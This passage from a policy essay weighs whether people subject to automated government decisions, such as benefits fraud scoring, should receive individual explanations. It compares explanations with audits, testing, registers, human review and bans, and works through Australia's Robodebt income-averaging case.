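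Bordt and colleagues argue that once an examiner can run the system, the authority's explanations become useless, because the examiner can test for discrimination directly. That is largely true for an examiner, but Ms A can't run the system. The argument is a good reason not to accept an authority's explanations as proof that its model is fair, but it doesn't justify withholding them from applicants.

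### Which factors can people game?

Fraud offices worry that if applicants learn which facts raise their scores, dishonest ones will hide those facts and the checks will catch fewer of them. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines this objection alongside others, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public and of a company's competitive edge. Those objections concern full transparency, which goes well beyond a letter to one applicant about her own result.

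How much harm a letter could do depends on the factor.

| Factor in the letter | What an applicant could do about it | Risk to fraud checks |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Nothing, if the office takes it from an official register | None |
| Address mismatch | Correct the record, or keep giving an old address after moving | Some, but the office also gets better data |
| Recent income change | Report it late | Serious, unless employers report pay directly |
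| Wording of the claim form | Copy phrases that score low | Serious |

The Danish study shows the same difference. The programmes students applied for, and the order in which they ranked them, helped predict who would graduate. But applicants could change those choices to improve their scores, while their old school grades are fixed. Denmark's admission system ignores application information to prevent this. A benefits office could likewise ignore factors that are easy to fake, or check them against another source.

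Secrecy also protects an office less than it might think. A criminal group that submits 200 false claims can work out which ones trigger reviews, while an honest applicant who submits only one cannot. The office could select some applicants for review at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding one by giving the right answers. These reviews would also show how much fraud the model misses.

Some explanations would still do real damage, for example by revealing that an informant had reported someone. In such cases the office could give Ms A a partial explanation and give the full one to a court or regulator, as the GDPR already allows for trade secrets. The office would have to defend this exception, which would apply only to particular facts. It wouldn't justify withholding an address mismatch that Ms A could easily correct.

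### Leaving individuals to find the faults

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right well, and many of the worst faults affect whole groups and can't be seen in a single case. Bordt and colleagues quote their warning that the search for this right could "nurture a new kind of transparency fallacy", and take it to mean that explanations could become a box-ticking exercise.

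Suppose a faulty rule wrongly selects 500 people for review, and ten of them appeal. Ten caseworkers might each correct one file without noticing that the errors have the same cause. The other 490 files would stay uncorrected, and the government could point out that everyone received an explanation and few complained.

One reply is that a right doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and nothing stops a government from both explaining decisions and auditing its systems. Organizations such as the Dutch nursery can also collect letters from many people. But a government with a limited budget may still choose letters over audits because they are cheaper. Edwards and Veale's argument is therefore the strongest one against the idea that explanations are enough, though it does little to show that people shouldn't get them.

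### What the substitutes can detect

The proposed substitutes differ greatly in which faults they can find. The table covers three kinds: a wrong address in one file, a model that disadvantages foreigners, and a rule that the law doesn't permit.

| Safeguard | Wrong data about one person | Unfair effect on a group | Unlawful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Only as an overall error rate | Yes, with data on the group | Only if lawyers take part |
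| Outside audit | Only in the files it samples | Yes | If the auditor may assess legality |
| Public register of systems | No | Only if it includes test results | Possibly, if it gives the rule and its legal basis |
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer has other evidence | Rarely, one file at a time | Rarely, if the reviewer's job is to apply the rule |
| Ban on certain uses | No | Prevents it where the ban applies | Prevents it where the ban applies |
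| Explanation to the individual | Yes, if the person recognizes the error | Only if a factor is plainly improper | Possibly, if it cites the law |

Besides a ban, testing is the only safeguard that can work before anyone is harmed. The test has to match the actual use, because a model that predicts fraud well among the self-employed may do badly with students. Outside audits can find problems that appear later, but they are expensive. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with all the code and data, an examiner would need a lot of staff and resources to check a system built by a large team.

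Supporters of human review often overlook its drawbacks. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that using algorithms for Danish admissions would cost 16.6 million US dollars a year to run, including 15.6 million from people overriding the algorithm and making worse choices. Overrides can also affect other people. When a university has a fixed number of places, admitting one more student by hand means rejecting someone else. If the benefits office has to fill a quota of 100 reviews a week, removing Ms A from the list puts another applicant on it.

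The bluntest option is to ban black-box models. Bordt and colleagues think a society has to do this, and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models instead, if it is unwilling to leave any discretion to whoever runs a black box. A ban would solve the problem of choosing among explanations, but an interpretable model can still apply a bad rule.

None of these safeguards can solve some problems. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* points out that policies are often compromises between people with different goals, while an algorithm needs a clear goal. Its example is the algorithm that produced UK school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. If politicians haven't decided whether grades should match previous years or reward each pupil's own work, an explanation or audit can't settle the question.

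### Robodebt

The Australian program known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's annual income evenly over the year by dividing it by 26. This calculation was easy to understand, but the law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above 150 dollars a fortnight. A woman earns 26,000 dollars in half a year, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The program averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, and calculates that she was overpaid 425 dollars in each fortnight she claimed. She gets a demand for 5,525 dollars that she doesn't owe. The average would have been correct if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, so the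 method could look reliable if someone tested it only on people with steady jobs.

A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in debts from some 433,000 people.

Robodebt could easily have met ISO/IEC 22989's definition of explainability. "We divided your annual income by 26" names the important factor, is true and is easy to understand. A letter saying this would have helped the woman, because she could have replied with her payslips. But it wouldn't have told her that the government had no right to use the method on anyone. To show that, it would also have had to state the legal ground. If the letter had said that her benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, and that the department had not checked those amounts, the contradiction would have been easy to see.

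Not all of the substitutes would have done better for Robodebt. A ban on black boxes wouldn't have applied, because the calculation was a simple division. A public register would have helped only if it described the averaging and gave its legal basis. A human reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved every debt, but one who obtained payslips from employers would have found the errors. Staff had obtained payslips more often before Robodebt, which was meant to save money partly by cutting that work. A test using the real payslips of a few hundred people with irregular work would almost certainly have exposed the false debts before the program began.

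Several people did find the legal fault. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the program went ahead with the law unchanged. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, investigated in 2017 but did not declare the method unlawful. A royal commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on an appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the program. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

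So the main failure was that nobody who found the fault could make the government stop. Replacing explanations with audits wouldn't change that, since officials can mislead auditors as well as claimants. It would also remove the best safeguard for finding errors in a single file. The other safeguards work better alongside explanations than in place of them, except for decisions so minor that a wrong one hardly matters.

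They would also work better if the law connected them. For example, when someone wins a challenge because of a flaw in the method, and not just the facts of her own case, the law could require the authority to publish the ruling and then either appeal or recheck every decision it made by the same method. Under that rule, Carney's first decision would have forced the government to defend averaging in court or reopen all the debts based on it, more than two years before Amato's case.
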